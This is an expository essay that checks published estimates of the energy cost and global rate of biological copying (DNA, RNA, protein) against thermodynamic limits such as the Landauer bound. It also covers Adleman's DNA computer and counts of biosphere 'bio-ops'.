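Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, argued that copying can use almost no energy if it goes slowly enough. His example was RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. At each step the enzyme attaches a nucleotide to the end of the RNA, releases two of the nucleotide's phosphates as pyrophosphate, and moves one letter along the DNA. Like every chemical reaction, this one can run backwards. Now and then the enzyme picks up a pyrophosphate, uses it to detach the last nucleotide, and moves back one letter. The concentrations of the surrounding molecules determine which way the enzyme moves overall.

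If each forward step dissipates an energy ε, the ratio of forward to backward steps is e^(ε/kT). In a growing bacterium, other reactions keep supplying nucleotides and removing pyrophosphate. The enzyme runs forward at about 30 letters a second, dissipates about 20 kT per letter, and makes less than one mistake per 10,000 letters. In a laboratory, a chemist can bring the concentrations much closer to equilibrium. With nucleotides at 10% above their equilibrium level, the enzyme takes 11 steps forward for every 10 back, so each letter gained dissipates kT ln(11/10), or about 0.1 kT. The enzyme also copies more slowly, because near equilibrium its speed falls in proportion to ε.

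Bennett's figure of 0.1 kT is about a fourteenth of kT ln 4, the supposed minimum for choosing a letter. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. kT ln 4 is the work per letter needed to turn a random mixture into a particular sequence. In a slow enough process, that work stays in the finished string, as the work of winding a spring stays in the spring. Bennett's 0.1 kT is the part that turns into heat. The phosphates on the incoming nucleotides supply the stored work.

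In *Fundamental costs in the production and destruction of persistent polymer copies*, Ouldridge and ten Wolde (2016) showed that making a copy that separates from its template always requires this stored work. Attraction between matching letters helps the copy form, but pulling the copy off the template takes back whatever the attraction contributed. They checked this with an idealised procedure that brings the first link of a new chain to the template, slowly raises the concentration of building blocks until the chain is complete, and then pulls the chain off. The strength of the attraction cancels out of the total work. A more accurate copy takes more work because its sequence is less random.

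Whether the cell loses that work depends on what later happens to the copy. Cells break down old RNA and proteins with enzymes that don't match them against a template, which turns the stored energy into heat. Bennett had put this loss at kT ln m or more per link, where m is the number of kinds of building block. Ouldridge and ten Wolde found that the loss is smaller when the strings are very varied, because there is less order to destroy, but the correction is slight for real cells. A cell that makes RNA and later breaks it down this way therefore loses at least nearly kT ln 4 per letter, however slowly it copies. DNA that passes to a daughter cell keeps its stored energy, although the parent could recover it only by destroying the daughter's copy.

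An enzyme makes more copying errors when it uses less energy per step. Bennett considered an enzyme that adds a wrong letter once in every 10,000 moves, counting moves in both directions. When it takes 11 steps forward for every 10 back, it makes 21 moves for each letter it gains, so it has more chances to make mistakes. He estimated about one error per thousand letters at 0.1 kT per step, and a nearly random copy at 0.0001 kT. A better enzyme could make fewer mistakes at the same energy, so he saw no fundamental minimum energy for a given level of accuracy.

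Ouldridge and ten Wolde reached a stricter conclusion for copiers that run continuously by themselves. Once a copy has left its template, the attraction between matching letters no longer makes a correct sequence more stable than a wrong one. Correct letters can outnumber wrong ones only by joining faster, and that advantage disappears at equilibrium, where every reaction has time to reverse. Such a copier therefore has to dissipate some energy to achieve any accuracy, though the result doesn't set a fixed number of joules per letter.

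When copying DNA, cells use extra energy to proofread. In Bennett's account, a second reaction removes letters from the end of the new strand, mostly wrong ones but sometimes right ones, and the copying enzyme tries again. When cells drive both reactions strongly forward, the overall error rate is the product of the two rates. If copying makes one error in 10,000 and proofreading misses one error in 100, the final rate is one in a million. Some of the energy that looks wasted compared with kT ln 4 therefore makes copying faster and the genome more reliable.

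### The heat from a dividing bacterium

Another estimate covers a whole cell. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, calculated how much heat an *E. coli* bacterium must give off when it divides. He started from a general result in physics: the less likely a process is to run in reverse, the more entropy it must produce. For a cell this becomes

heat ÷ kT ≥ ln(P₁ ÷ P₂) − ΔS

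where P₁ is the probability that one cell becomes two in a given time, P₂ is the probability of the reverse, and ΔS is the change in the entropy of the cells and their food.

In the reverse process, one of the two cells would have to turn back into the food and oxygen it was made from. Nobody has ever seen this happen, so England estimated the probability of a more likely event, the spontaneous breaking of all the cell's peptide bonds, which link its amino acids. *E. coli* has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each would last around 600 years in water. He then doubled the logarithm of the probability because the other cell would normally keep growing, and the likeliest way to end up with one new cell was for that cell to divide and one of its daughters to disintegrate too.

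For a division time of 20 minutes, the minimum heat came to 6.7 × 10¹⁰ kT, or 42 kT per peptide bond. The bacterium's measured heat output is 220 kT per bond, about 5.2 times the minimum. According to MIT News, the finding shows that replication is "nearly as efficient as possible".

The ratio depends heavily on how England modelled the reverse process. In a 2012 draft of England's *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, the minimum was 75 kT per bond, and the bacterium gave off less than three times that. The published version used the same measured heat, number of bonds and bond lifetime, but calculated differently when the bonds would break and how many new ones the cell would make in the meantime. England expected a more accurate minimum to be higher, because the event he substituted for the reverse process leaves out turning carbon dioxide back into oxygen and food.

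Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, raised a more basic objection. The physics relates replication to its exact reverse, but cells die by falling apart into other products, through reactions that have no fixed relation to growth. England assumed that exact reversal is always rarer than such breakdown, but Kolchinsky pointed out that it need not be. For a small self-copying RNA molecule that England also analysed, spontaneous breakdown takes about four years per letter, but the copying reaction can reverse in about a minute per letter when there is plenty of pyrophosphate.

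Kolchinsky also tried the bound with a decay rate that biologists do observe. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* cells die per generation, which gives a minimum of ln(1 ÷ 0.0005), or 7.6 kT, for a whole bacterium. That is less than the energy of one ATP molecule, and the real figure is about 50 billion times higher. This criticism doesn't refute the rule linking heat to exact reversal, but the number England used in it is a guess about an event with a probability of around e^(−67,000,000,000). The "less than six times" figure is therefore too uncertain to show that bacteria are near a physical limit.

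Reading the result as an efficiency score for replication has two further problems. Living organisms give off heat just by staying alive, as *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* (2016) points out, so some of the heat measured from *E. coli* does not come from making a second cell. The minimum is also not a limit on growth rate. England notes that *E. coli* might grow dramatically faster while giving off the same heat, without violating the second law of thermodynamics. He expects the slowest chemical reactions in the cell to restrict its growth much more tightly.

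The ratio of heat to the minimum depends heavily on which minimum is used. The heat is 220 kT per peptide bond, or about 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at the bacterium's preferred temperature. This is around five times England's minimum and 73 times kT ln 20, the minimum for choosing an amino acid.

### Adleman's DNA computer

If the chemistry of DNA is so efficient, engineers might try to compute with it directly. In *Molecular Computation of Solutions to Combinatorial Problems* (1994), the computer scientist Leonard Adleman describes how he used DNA to solve a small routing puzzle. The puzzle had seven points with one-way links between some of them, and the task was to find a route from a given start to a given finish that visited every other point exactly once.

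Adleman gave each point a random sequence of 20 DNA letters. For each link, he ordered strands that joined the second half of one point's sequence to the first half of the next point's. He also added strands complementary to the points' sequences. These strands held two matching links end to end while an enzyme joined them. When he mixed everything together, huge numbers of random routes formed at once.

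He then filtered the strands, first by copying only those with the right start and finish. He separated these by length and kept those with 140 letters, the length of a route through seven points. Then, for each intermediate point in turn, he used magnetic beads carrying the complementary sequence to pull out the strands that included that point. The strands left at the end encoded the correct route.

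Adleman estimated that the mixture had performed about 10¹⁴ joining operations. Joining takes about 8 kilocalories per mole, so one joule could in principle drive 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. By his figures, the Landauer bound allows 34 × 10¹⁹ irreversible operations per joule, only 17 times as many, and the supercomputers of the time managed at most 10⁹. The energy figure covers only the joining reaction, not making, copying or separating the strands, although Adleman expected these steps to use little energy compared with a supercomputer.

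The experiment took about seven days of laboratory work, though a person can solve the puzzle by looking at the diagram. At 10¹⁴ operations in a week, it averaged about 1.7 × 10⁸ a second. Adleman estimated that a desktop computer performed about 10⁶ operations a second and the fastest supercomputers about 10¹², so his test tube was about 170 times faster than the desktop and 6,000 times slower than the supercomputers. Nearly all of its operations were redundant, because he used about 3 × 10¹³ copies of each link when, in theory, a single molecule with the right route would have been enough.

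Larger puzzles need far more DNA. With a fixed start and finish, 30 points have 28! ≈ 3 × 10²⁹ possible orders. A double strand that encodes one order has 600 pairs of letters and weighs about 390,000 grams per mole, so a single copy of every order would weigh:

3 × 10²⁹ ÷ (6.02 × 10²³) × 390,000 g ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ grams

That is about 200,000 tonnes. Puzzles with few links need less DNA, and Adleman called his method naive and expected better ones. But he also expected the amount of DNA to grow exponentially with the number of points. Larger experiments would also have more errors, because the enzyme sometimes joins the wrong strands and the beads can lose correct routes or keep wrong ones.

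The narrow range of operations was another obstacle. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers is easy for an electronic computer, but Adleman thought it would be daunting with the molecular methods of the time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computing Genetically Takes Less Time, More Test Tubes* reported that the molecules explore vast numbers of possibilities together, but the chemistry takes hours or days. Adleman's energy figure shows that one chemical step can use very little energy, but a computer has to combine such steps into useful work, and the filtering took most of the time.

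### How close to the limit cells compute

The popular reading is most accurate for adding one link to a chain. For proteins, most reasonable ways of counting put the energy used at between 13 and 64 times the minimum, and adding a letter to RNA falls in the same range. The reading is much weaker for whole cells, since small bacteria use most of their translation for repairs. Larger structures are much further above the minimum. Bennett estimated that one nerve cell firing uses about 10¹¹ kT.

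He attributed the difference to size. The parts of a ribosome or a polymerase are single molecules, and moving them takes energy not far above kT. Nerve cells and electronic components are much bigger, so switching them quickly takes much more. One ATP molecule releases about 19 kT, so a ribosome that uses a few ATP molecules for each link will be within a factor of ten or a hundred of kT ln 20, whether or not natural selection has favoured efficiency. Kempes and colleagues accept that most chemical processes that could do the same job might be about as efficient. The ratio of 26 is therefore poor evidence that evolution has pushed translation close to a physical limit.

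In 2017 they estimated that the best supercomputers used 5.27 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit operation, about 180 million times the Landauer bound, and concluded that translation was about a million times more efficient relative to its own minimum. Computers have improved a great deal since then. The comparison was also uneven, because a supercomputer's energy use includes memory, communication and clock signals, while the ribosome's figure of four ATP excludes the energy needed to make the amino acids.

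Wolpert and colleagues question whether the Landauer bound is a useful standard for either. A computer is built from separate parts, and that alone can make the bound unreachable. Suppose two bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 but always have the same value. Together they hold one bit of uncertainty, so a device that erased them jointly would need only kT ln 2. Two separate devices, each working perfectly on its own bit, would use twice that. The extra kT ln 2 comes from using separate devices, so improving either device would not remove it.

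The bound can even fall to zero. A cell or circuit in a steady state has the same entropy at the end of a cycle as at the beginning, so kT × (S₀ − S₁) is zero and any real energy use is infinitely many times the minimum. Kempes and colleagues avoid this by analysing a single step with a clear start and finish. That is legitimate, but the factor of 26 applies to that step and is a poor measure of the surrounding cell's efficiency.

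A better benchmark would be the least energy needed to do a job at a given speed and accuracy, with parts that can interact only in certain ways. Wolpert and colleagues argue that newer methods in physics can begin to supply these minimums. They would be higher than the Landauer bound, so both ribosomes and chips are closer to what is achievable under their own constraints than their Landauer ratios suggest. But a ribosome has to work in warm water, run on ATP and assemble from parts that a cell can make, and a chip designer faces none of those constraints.

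## How many copying steps life performs each second

The energy test requires the number of steps per second as well as the energy used per step. Published estimates of how fast all life copies DNA, RNA and protein range from 10²⁴ to more than 10³⁹ operations a second. They differ mainly because some researchers estimated how much DNA and protein organisms make in a year, while others multiplied the amount that organisms contain by the speed of one enzyme. Differences in units explain very little of the range.

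### Laughlin's estimate from new growth

Laughlin first published his estimate in 2014 and repeated it in *the singularity*. He started from the mass of living matter that grows each year, water included, converted it to cells, and counted the DNA that each cell copies when it divides:

10¹⁸ g per year ÷ 10⁻⁹ g per cell = 10²⁷ new cells per year

10²⁷ cells × 10⁹ pairs of DNA letters = 10³⁶ pairs per year

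10³⁶ pairs × 10 bit operations ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ s) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁹ bit operations per second

Before conversion to bits, the estimate is 3.2 × 10²⁸ base pairs a second, or 6.3 × 10²⁸ nucleotide operations. At 12 ATP per operation, copying would need 6 × 10¹⁰ watts. This is well within life's energy supply, at about 0.02% of the 2.8 × 10¹⁴ watts available for chemistry outside photosynthesis.

The first input is sound. Net production is about 137 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Carbon makes up roughly half of dry biomass, so if living tissue is 70% water, the wet mass is 1.37 × 10¹⁷ × 2 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁷ grams. Animals and bacteria that feed on this material also grow, so the true total is somewhat higher.

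The mass of a cell and the size of its genome are much weaker inputs. Only their ratio affects the result. Laughlin's round numbers give a ratio of 10¹⁸ pairs of DNA letters per gram, and most real cells have more pairs per gram than that. The table below uses genome sizes and an animal cell mass from Landenmark and colleagues, and bacterial masses from *Prokaryotes* (Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe, 1998), again assuming 70% water. The last column gives the rate if all new biomass consisted of that type of cell.

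| Type of cell | Wet mass (g) | DNA (pairs) | Pairs per gram | Pairs copied per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughlin's typical cell | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 3.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Animal cell, two genome copies | 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 × 10⁹ | 8.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.8 × 10²⁹ |
| Soil bacterium | 6.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Ocean bacterium | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 7.6 × 10²⁹ |

The last row is probably a little high, because many ocean bacteria have smaller genomes than the average used here. If ocean bacteria made up 10% of new biomass and Laughlin's typical cells the rest, life would copy about 10²⁹ base pairs a second, three times his figure. Logares (2024), in *Decoding populations in the ocean microbiome*, gives ocean microbes' share of the world's primary production as 46%. If bacteria made up that share of new biomass, the rate would be 3.7 × 10²⁹, but their share must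 be lower because those microbes include algae with much larger cells.

Wood, by contrast, lowers the estimate. A typical wood cell builds a thick wall and then dies, so most of the dry mass of wood is wall material, which contains no DNA. According to *The Woody Planet*, the trunks and stems of trees hold about 70% of all plant biomass. If half of each year's growth contained no DNA, the estimate would fall by half.

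Laughlin gave no derivation for ten bit operations per base pair. A choice among four letters carries only two bits, and the second strand adds no information. Counting two bits instead of ten would reduce his total to 6 × 10²⁸.

He also proposed a unit, the oklo, equal to one bit operation per gram of system mass per second. Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²⁷ grams, so his estimate of life's copying rate works out to about 50 oklo. He suggested that things start to get interesting once a planet passes 1 oklo, and later conceded that the unit had "gained zero traction in any community". The result depends heavily on which mass is counted, because nearly all of Earth's mass is rock and metal that takes no part in the copying. Dividing the same copying rate by the 2 × 10¹⁸ grams of biomass that Landenmark and colleagues estimate would give 1.6 × 10¹¹ oklo.

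Kempes and colleagues adopted the unit, but they counted amino acid operations instead of bits and divided by the mass of a single cell. The rate per gram stayed within a factor of ten across most sizes of bacteria, but rose steeply in the largest, which need many more ribosomes. Mammalian cells matched the rate of an average bacterium, and yeast was about ten times faster.

### Counting new cells

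Whitman and colleagues offer a way to check Laughlin's figure without guessing what a typical cell is like. They estimated the number of prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea, single-celled organisms without a nucleus) on Earth and divided each population by the average time it takes to replace itself.

| Habitat | Cells | Replacement time | New cells per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper 200 m of ocean, cells living on organic matter | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 16 days | 8.2 × 10²⁹ |
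| Ocean, photosynthetic cells | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 days | 7.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Ocean below 200 m | 8.2 × 10²⁸ | 300 days | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Soil | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 900 days | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Deep sediment and rock | 4.9 × 10³⁰ | 1,500 years | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Guts of domestic mammals | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 day | 2 × 10²⁷ |

The total is 1.7 × 10³⁰ new cells a year. Over 90% of prokaryotes live deep underground or under the seabed, yet they produce only about 0.2% of the new cells. The ocean produces 94%. With an average genome of 3.2 million pairs:

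1.7 × 10³⁰ × 3.2 × 10⁶ ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ s) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁹ pairs per second

This is more than five times Laughlin's count of pairs for all life, and it leaves out plants, animals, fungi and algae. It needs about 3 × 10¹¹ watts, or 0.1% of the budget.

Whitman and colleagues estimated the largest group's replacement time from its food supply. They assumed that prokaryotes eat all the organic matter consumed in the upper ocean and turn a fifth of the carbon into new cells. This means the average cell cannot divide more often than once every 6 to 25 days, depending on how much carbon it contains. Other researchers had reported 2.5 to 27 days for the same waters, so the estimate is at least plausible. The rate of the slow replacement underground is much less certain, but even a tenfold error would barely change the total.

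At two bits per base pair, the DNA copied to make new prokaryotes amounts to about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second, very close to Laughlin's estimate of 3 × 10²⁹. He assumed too little DNA per gram and too many bits per base pair, and the two errors nearly cancel.

Kempes and colleagues estimated that the whole biosphere performs 2.54 × 10²⁹ nucleotide operations a second in copying DNA, and wrote that this agreed well with Laughlin's figure of 3 × 10²⁹. The two numbers are close partly because their units differ. Kempes and colleagues counted letters along the genome, while Laughlin counted bit operations. Laughlin's figure in base pairs is 3.2 × 10²⁸ a second, about an eighth of theirs. Their estimate is much closer to the 1.7 × 10²⁹ calculated from Whitman's cell count.

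Viruses may copy a large amount of DNA as well. Rohwer and Barott (2012), in *Viral information*, start from 10³¹ viruses on Earth, assume that an equal number of new ones replaces them every week, and give each new virus 50,000 pairs:

10³¹ ÷ 604,800 s × 50,000 ≈ 8 × 10²⁹ pairs per second

Rohwer and Barott put the rate at more than 10³⁰ base pairs a second. Copying at that rate would take under 1% of life's energy, so the estimate can't be rejected on energy grounds. But they also infer that viruses kill about 10²⁴ microbes a second, or 3 × 10³¹ a year, which is 19 times the number of births Whitman and colleagues estimate. At that rate, the world's prokaryotes would be gone in two months. Viruses are probably replaced weekly only where cells are active. Logares gives about 10³⁰ viruses for the ocean. If only those were replaced every week, they would account for 8 × 10²⁸ base pairs a second,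 and microbial deaths would be within a factor of two of births.

### The stock of DNA

Landenmark and colleagues first estimated that all living things together contain 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs of DNA, with an uncertainty of 3.6 × 10³⁷. That much DNA would weigh about 50 billion tonnes.

| Group | DNA (pairs) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 3.6 × 10³⁷ | 3.4 × 10³⁷ |
| Prokaryotes | 1.6 × 10³⁷ | 1.1 × 10³⁷ |
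| Animals | 4.2 × 10³⁵ | 1.5 × 10³⁵ |
| Viruses | 4.0 × 10³⁵ | 3.4 × 10³⁵ |
| Single-celled organisms with a nucleus | 1.3 × 10³⁵ | 0.9 × 10³⁵ |
| Fungi | 1.7 × 10³³ | 3.4 × 10³³ |

The prokaryote estimate multiplies Whitman's 5 × 10³⁰ cells by an average genome size. The plant estimate averages four published figures for total biomass, divides by an assumed cell mass of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ grams, and multiplies by an average plant genome size of nearly six billion base pairs. The paper's printed count of 2.4 × 10²⁸ plant cells comes from the sum of the four biomass figures, but its DNA estimate uses their average. Two methods for animals, one based on the total mass of each major group and the other on the density of animals in each habitat, gave 4.2 × 10³⁵ and 3.7 × 10³⁵ base pairs. The estimate for single-celled organisms with a nucleus is based on samples from a few places, including an Austrian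 meadow and a Puerto Rican rainforest.

Landenmark and colleagues call the total a lower bound, largely because they counted only one copy of the genome per cell in every group except animals. Plants in their database average 2.9 copies, and one known bacterium has about 120.

Phosphorus suggests that the plant figure is nevertheless too high. Each nucleotide contains one phosphorus atom, so each pair contains two, and the DNA attributed to plants would contain

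3.65 × 10³⁷ × 2 × 31 g ÷ (6.02 × 10²³) ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁵ grams of phosphorus

Whitman and colleagues estimated, from typical ratios of carbon to phosphorus, that all the world's plants contain only 1.05 × 10¹⁵ grams of phosphorus. The estimated plant DNA alone would need 3.6 times that, and plants also need phosphorus for RNA, membranes and ATP. One likely reason for the discrepancy is wood, because dividing the mass of a trunk by the mass of a living cell overstates the number of cells. Another is the average genome size. Landenmark and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how biomass is split between species with large and small genomes, so a plain average over a database may give far too much weight to rare plants with enormous genomes. If the phosphorus estimate is right, plants have at most 10³⁷ base pairs, and the total for all life is below 2.7 × 10³⁷.

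The paper's own cross-checks gave the same order of magnitude as its total, but they are weaker than they look:

- **Water.** Ten micrograms of DNA per litre in 1.4 × 10²¹ litres gives 1.4 × 10³⁷ pairs. This is dissolved DNA, and the main count leaves out DNA outside cells.
- **Soil.** Ten micrograms per gram in 1.1 × 10²¹ grams gives 1.1 × 10³⁷ pairs. Soil samples include microbes but leave out the trees, which hold most of the plant biomass.
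- **Carbon.** If DNA makes up 3% of 2,000 billion tonnes of organic carbon, the total is 5.9 × 10³⁷ pairs. *The Woody Planet* gives only 550 billion tonnes for everything alive, which would reduce the result to 1.6 × 10³⁷.

The estimate of total bacterial DNA is also uncertain. Kempes and colleagues found that it varies about tenfold with the assumed average cell size, and that it matches the 1.6 × 10³⁷ above only if small bacteria make up most of the biomass. But an error of a factor of three or ten in the amount of DNA matters far less for judging a claim about computation than the next step does.

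### From a stock to a speed

To turn the stock into a speed, Landenmark and colleagues multiplied it by 30 letters a second, a typical rate for the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA:

5.3 × 10³⁷ × 30 ≈ 1.6 × 10³⁹ nucleotide operations per second

Landenmark and colleagues described 10³⁹ operations a second as the potential computational power of the biosphere if organisms were transcribing all their DNA at once, and said that nobody could yet reliably estimate the share actually being transcribed. The paper's abstract mentions only speeds "exceeding" 10²⁴ operations a second, which is consistent with the larger figure. No calculation in the paper leads to 10²⁴. It is a round threshold that comes from the prefix yotta in the paper's unit, the yottaNOPS (NOPS stands for nucleotide operations per second).

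Kempes and colleagues nevertheless cite 10²⁴ per second as the low end of earlier estimates. That is far too low for all life on Earth. Divided among 5 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes, it means each cell would copy one letter of RNA every two months. At two ATP per letter, all the transcription on Earth would need only 160 kilowatts, about the power of a car engine.

The larger figure fails in the other direction:

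1.6 × 10³⁹ × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁰ watts

That is about 1,500 times the energy of all the sunlight reaching Earth and 900,000 times the energy life has for chemistry outside photosynthesis. Even if enzymes were efficient enough to use only kT ln 4 per letter, the calculated copying rate would still require more than 50 times the sunlight.

Low activity in nature is part of the explanation. Landenmark and colleagues mention that *E. coli* transcribes about 25% of its genes when it is active at 37 °C, and that the share in the wild is probably much lower. But even 25% would leave 4 × 10³⁸ operations a second. The bigger problem is that 30 letters a second is the speed of one enzyme working at one place. Multiplying that speed by the number of base pairs assumes that an enzyme is working at every pair, but each enzyme covers dozens of pairs, and an *E. coli* cell has a few thousand of these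 enzymes for its 4.6 million pairs.

### A limit from the power of single cells

Scharf and Witkowski ran the same kind of test and used it to find a more realistic figure. They assumed 10⁻¹⁹ joules per letter and concluded that less than a millionth of the world's DNA could be undergoing transcription at any moment. To narrow this down, they turned to microbes in places with little energy. The median power there ranges from 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰ watts per cell, for microbes that make methane, to 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts, for those that use oxygen to break down organic matter. An average prokaryote transcribing its whole genome in the way the 10³⁹ figure assumes would need

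3.2 × 10⁶ × 30 × 10⁻¹⁹ J ≈ 10⁻¹¹ watts

The cells therefore have enough power for only 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ of that activity. Multiplying the 10³⁹ by these fractions gives an upper limit of 10³⁰ to 10³² letters a second. Scharf and Witkowski put the power required at 100 gigawatts to 1 terawatt, but 10³² letters a second at 10⁻¹⁹ joules per letter requires 10 terawatts. The error doesn't matter, because 10 terawatts is still under 4% of the budget.

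The method applies a share derived from prokaryotes to a stock of DNA that is mostly attributed to plants. Leaving out the stock avoids this mismatch. If 5 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes each have the power that Scharf and Witkowski quote and use all of it for transcription at two ATP per letter, they can copy between 5 × 10²⁹ and 7 × 10³¹ letters a second, which is nearly the same range. But cells in the sunlit ocean are much more active than those in starved sediments, so 10³² is a reasonable guide, not a strict ceiling. If the whole budget of 2.8 × 10¹⁴ watts went to copying at 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per letter, the strict ceiling would be 1.8 × 10³³ letters a second.

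### Proteins

Kempes and colleagues calculated two very different totals for protein synthesis. The total based on the growth rate of the slowest bacteria is 1.86 × 10³⁰ amino acid operations a second. At four ATP per operation, these need 6 × 10¹¹ watts, or 0.2% of the budget.

That figure is probably low, as they intended it to be. Whitman's new cells allow a rough check. An ocean bacterium has a dry mass of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, roughly half of it protein, and an amino acid in a protein chain weighs about 110 grams per mole. Each new cell therefore contains about 1.1 × 10⁸ amino acids:

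5.4 × 10²² new cells per second × 1.1 × 10⁸ ≈ 6 × 10³⁰ amino acid operations per second

This needs about 2 terawatts, still less than 1% of the budget. Plants, animals and the replacement of worn-out proteins would add more.

Kempes and colleagues also calculated how much protein the world's bacteria would make if all of them grew at their maximum rate. The total ranges from about 10³⁶ amino acid operations a second to several orders of magnitude more, depending on the average cell size. Even the lowest rate would require 3.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, nearly twice the sunlight reaching Earth. They point out that most of Earth's biomass grows far more slowly.

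### The estimates compared

The table shows the energy test for each figure. The test uses 12 ATP per letter of DNA, two per letter of RNA and four per amino acid, and a power budget of 2.8 × 10¹⁴ watts.

| Source | What it counts | Rate per second | Power needed (watts) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughlin, *the singularity* | DNA pairs copied by all life | 3.2 × 10²⁸ (3 × 10²⁹ bit operations) | 6 × 10¹⁰ | Passes; probably low in pairs |
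| Calculated from Whitman and colleagues | DNA pairs copied by prokaryotes | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10¹¹ | Passes |
| Kempes and colleagues, slow growth | DNA letters along the genome | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10¹¹ | Passes |
| Rohwer and Barott | DNA pairs copied for viruses | 10³⁰ | 2 × 10¹² | Passes, but kills more cells than are born |
| Landenmark and colleagues, abstract | RNA letters | More than 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁵ at the threshold | Passes, but is not an estimate |
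| Scharf and Witkowski | Upper limit on RNA letters | 10³⁰ to 10³² | 1.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.6 × 10¹³ | Passes |
| Landenmark and colleagues, text | RNA letters if all DNA were in use | 1.6 × 10³⁹ | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | Fails by a factor of 900,000 |
| Kempes and colleagues, slow growth | Amino acids added | 1.9 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10¹¹ | Passes; probably low |
| Kempes and colleagues, full speed | Amino acids added | 10³⁶ or more | 3 × 10¹⁷ or more | Fails by a factor of at least 1,100 |

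The figures for DNA and protein copying based on actual growth lie between about 10²⁸ and 10³¹ operations a second. Copying at these rates uses well under 1% of life's energy, so a shortage of energy does not limit the rate.

### The same text copied again

Nearly all of this copying reproduces sequences that already exist in many copies. *Estimate of the sequenced proportion of the global prokaryotic genome* gives 0.8 to 1.6 million kinds of prokaryote worldwide, where a kind is a group whose members share at least 97% of the letters in part of one marker gene. If each kind had one genome of 3.2 million pairs, the upper figure would give about 5 × 10¹² pairs of distinct sequence. At two bits per pair, this is 1.3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Prokaryotes copy 1.7 × 10²⁹ pairs a second, so they would copy each distinct pair about 3 × 10¹⁶ times a second on average.

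The number of kinds of microbe is disputed. *A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity* finds about a million times fewer than earlier predictions, while Logares cites roughly 10¹⁰ microbial species in the ocean alone. Microbes of the same kind can also carry quite different genes. But even with 10¹⁰ separate genomes, cells would copy each distinct base pair about five trillion times a second.

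Landenmark and colleagues counted every base pair as a unique piece of information. They argue that two organisms with identical DNA still interact differently with their surroundings, and that most species die out if their numbers fall too low. Each copy also takes energy to make. This is a good case for counting every copy when studying ecosystems, but not for treating every copy as a new result. A computer that writes the same file a billion times performs a billion write operations, but someone who wants the contents needs only one copy.

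Mutations give a rough idea of how much of the text is new. Whitman and colleagues use a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ mutations per gene each time a prokaryote copies its DNA. With about 3,200 genes per cell:

5.4 × 10²² new cells per second × 3,200 × 4 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁹ mutations per second

That is one change for every 2.5 billion pairs copied, and many of those changes must repeat ones that have already happened elsewhere. The repetition still helps evolution, because a huge population produces combinations of mutations that a small one would almost never reach. Whitman and colleagues calculate that four simultaneous mutations in any given gene shared by the bacteria of the upper ocean should occur about once every 24 minutes. But a comparison between life and machines based on new sequences should start from something like 10²⁰ a second, a billionth of the copying rate.

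## Counts that take in all chemistry or quantum states

Copying at the rates that pass the energy test uses well under 1% of life's energy. Cells spend much of the rest on other chemistry, such as breaking down sugar, pumping salts across membranes and contracting muscles. Lloyd and Reilly counted all of that as computation in May 2025 and got a larger total, 10³³ to 10³⁵ operations a second. In March 2025, Kurian had counted light-driven quantum states in protein fibres and got 10⁴¹.

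### Every chemical bond

Lloyd and Reilly's bio-ops are molecular changes with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond, absorbing a photon during photosynthesis or binding a signalling molecule at a synapse. They estimated the combined rate of these events by dividing the power that photosynthesis captures, which they put at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts, by the energy of a bond.

That energy varies a great deal. Covalent bonds, which hold the atoms of a molecule together, have 1 to 3 electronvolts. Hydrogen bonds, which hold the two strands of DNA together, have about a tenth as much, and the van der Waals attractions between neighbouring molecules are weaker still. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so using 1 electronvolt for the low estimate and 0.1 for the high one gives:

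10¹⁴ W ÷ (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J) ≈ 6 × 10³² per second

10¹⁵ W ÷ (1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ J) ≈ 6 × 10³⁴ per second

This agrees with the published range after rounding. The better power figure of 2.8 × 10¹⁴ watts gives 2 × 10³³ to 2 × 10³⁴, which is within the published range.

Counting photons gives a separate check that needs no assumption about bonds. Photosynthesis runs on about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ watts of light, and an average photon of that light carries 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Plants, algae and bacteria therefore absorb about 8 × 10³³ useful photons a second, and each absorption is a bio-op by definition. So 10³³ to 10³⁵ a second is a sensible range for the events on the list.

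To estimate the total for the whole history of life, Lloyd and Reilly multiplied the present rate by four billion years, or 1.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, and got 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² bio-ops. This assumes that life always had as much power as it has now. Land plants collect more than half of today's photosynthetic light but have existed for only about a ninth of life's history, so the average rate was probably lower.

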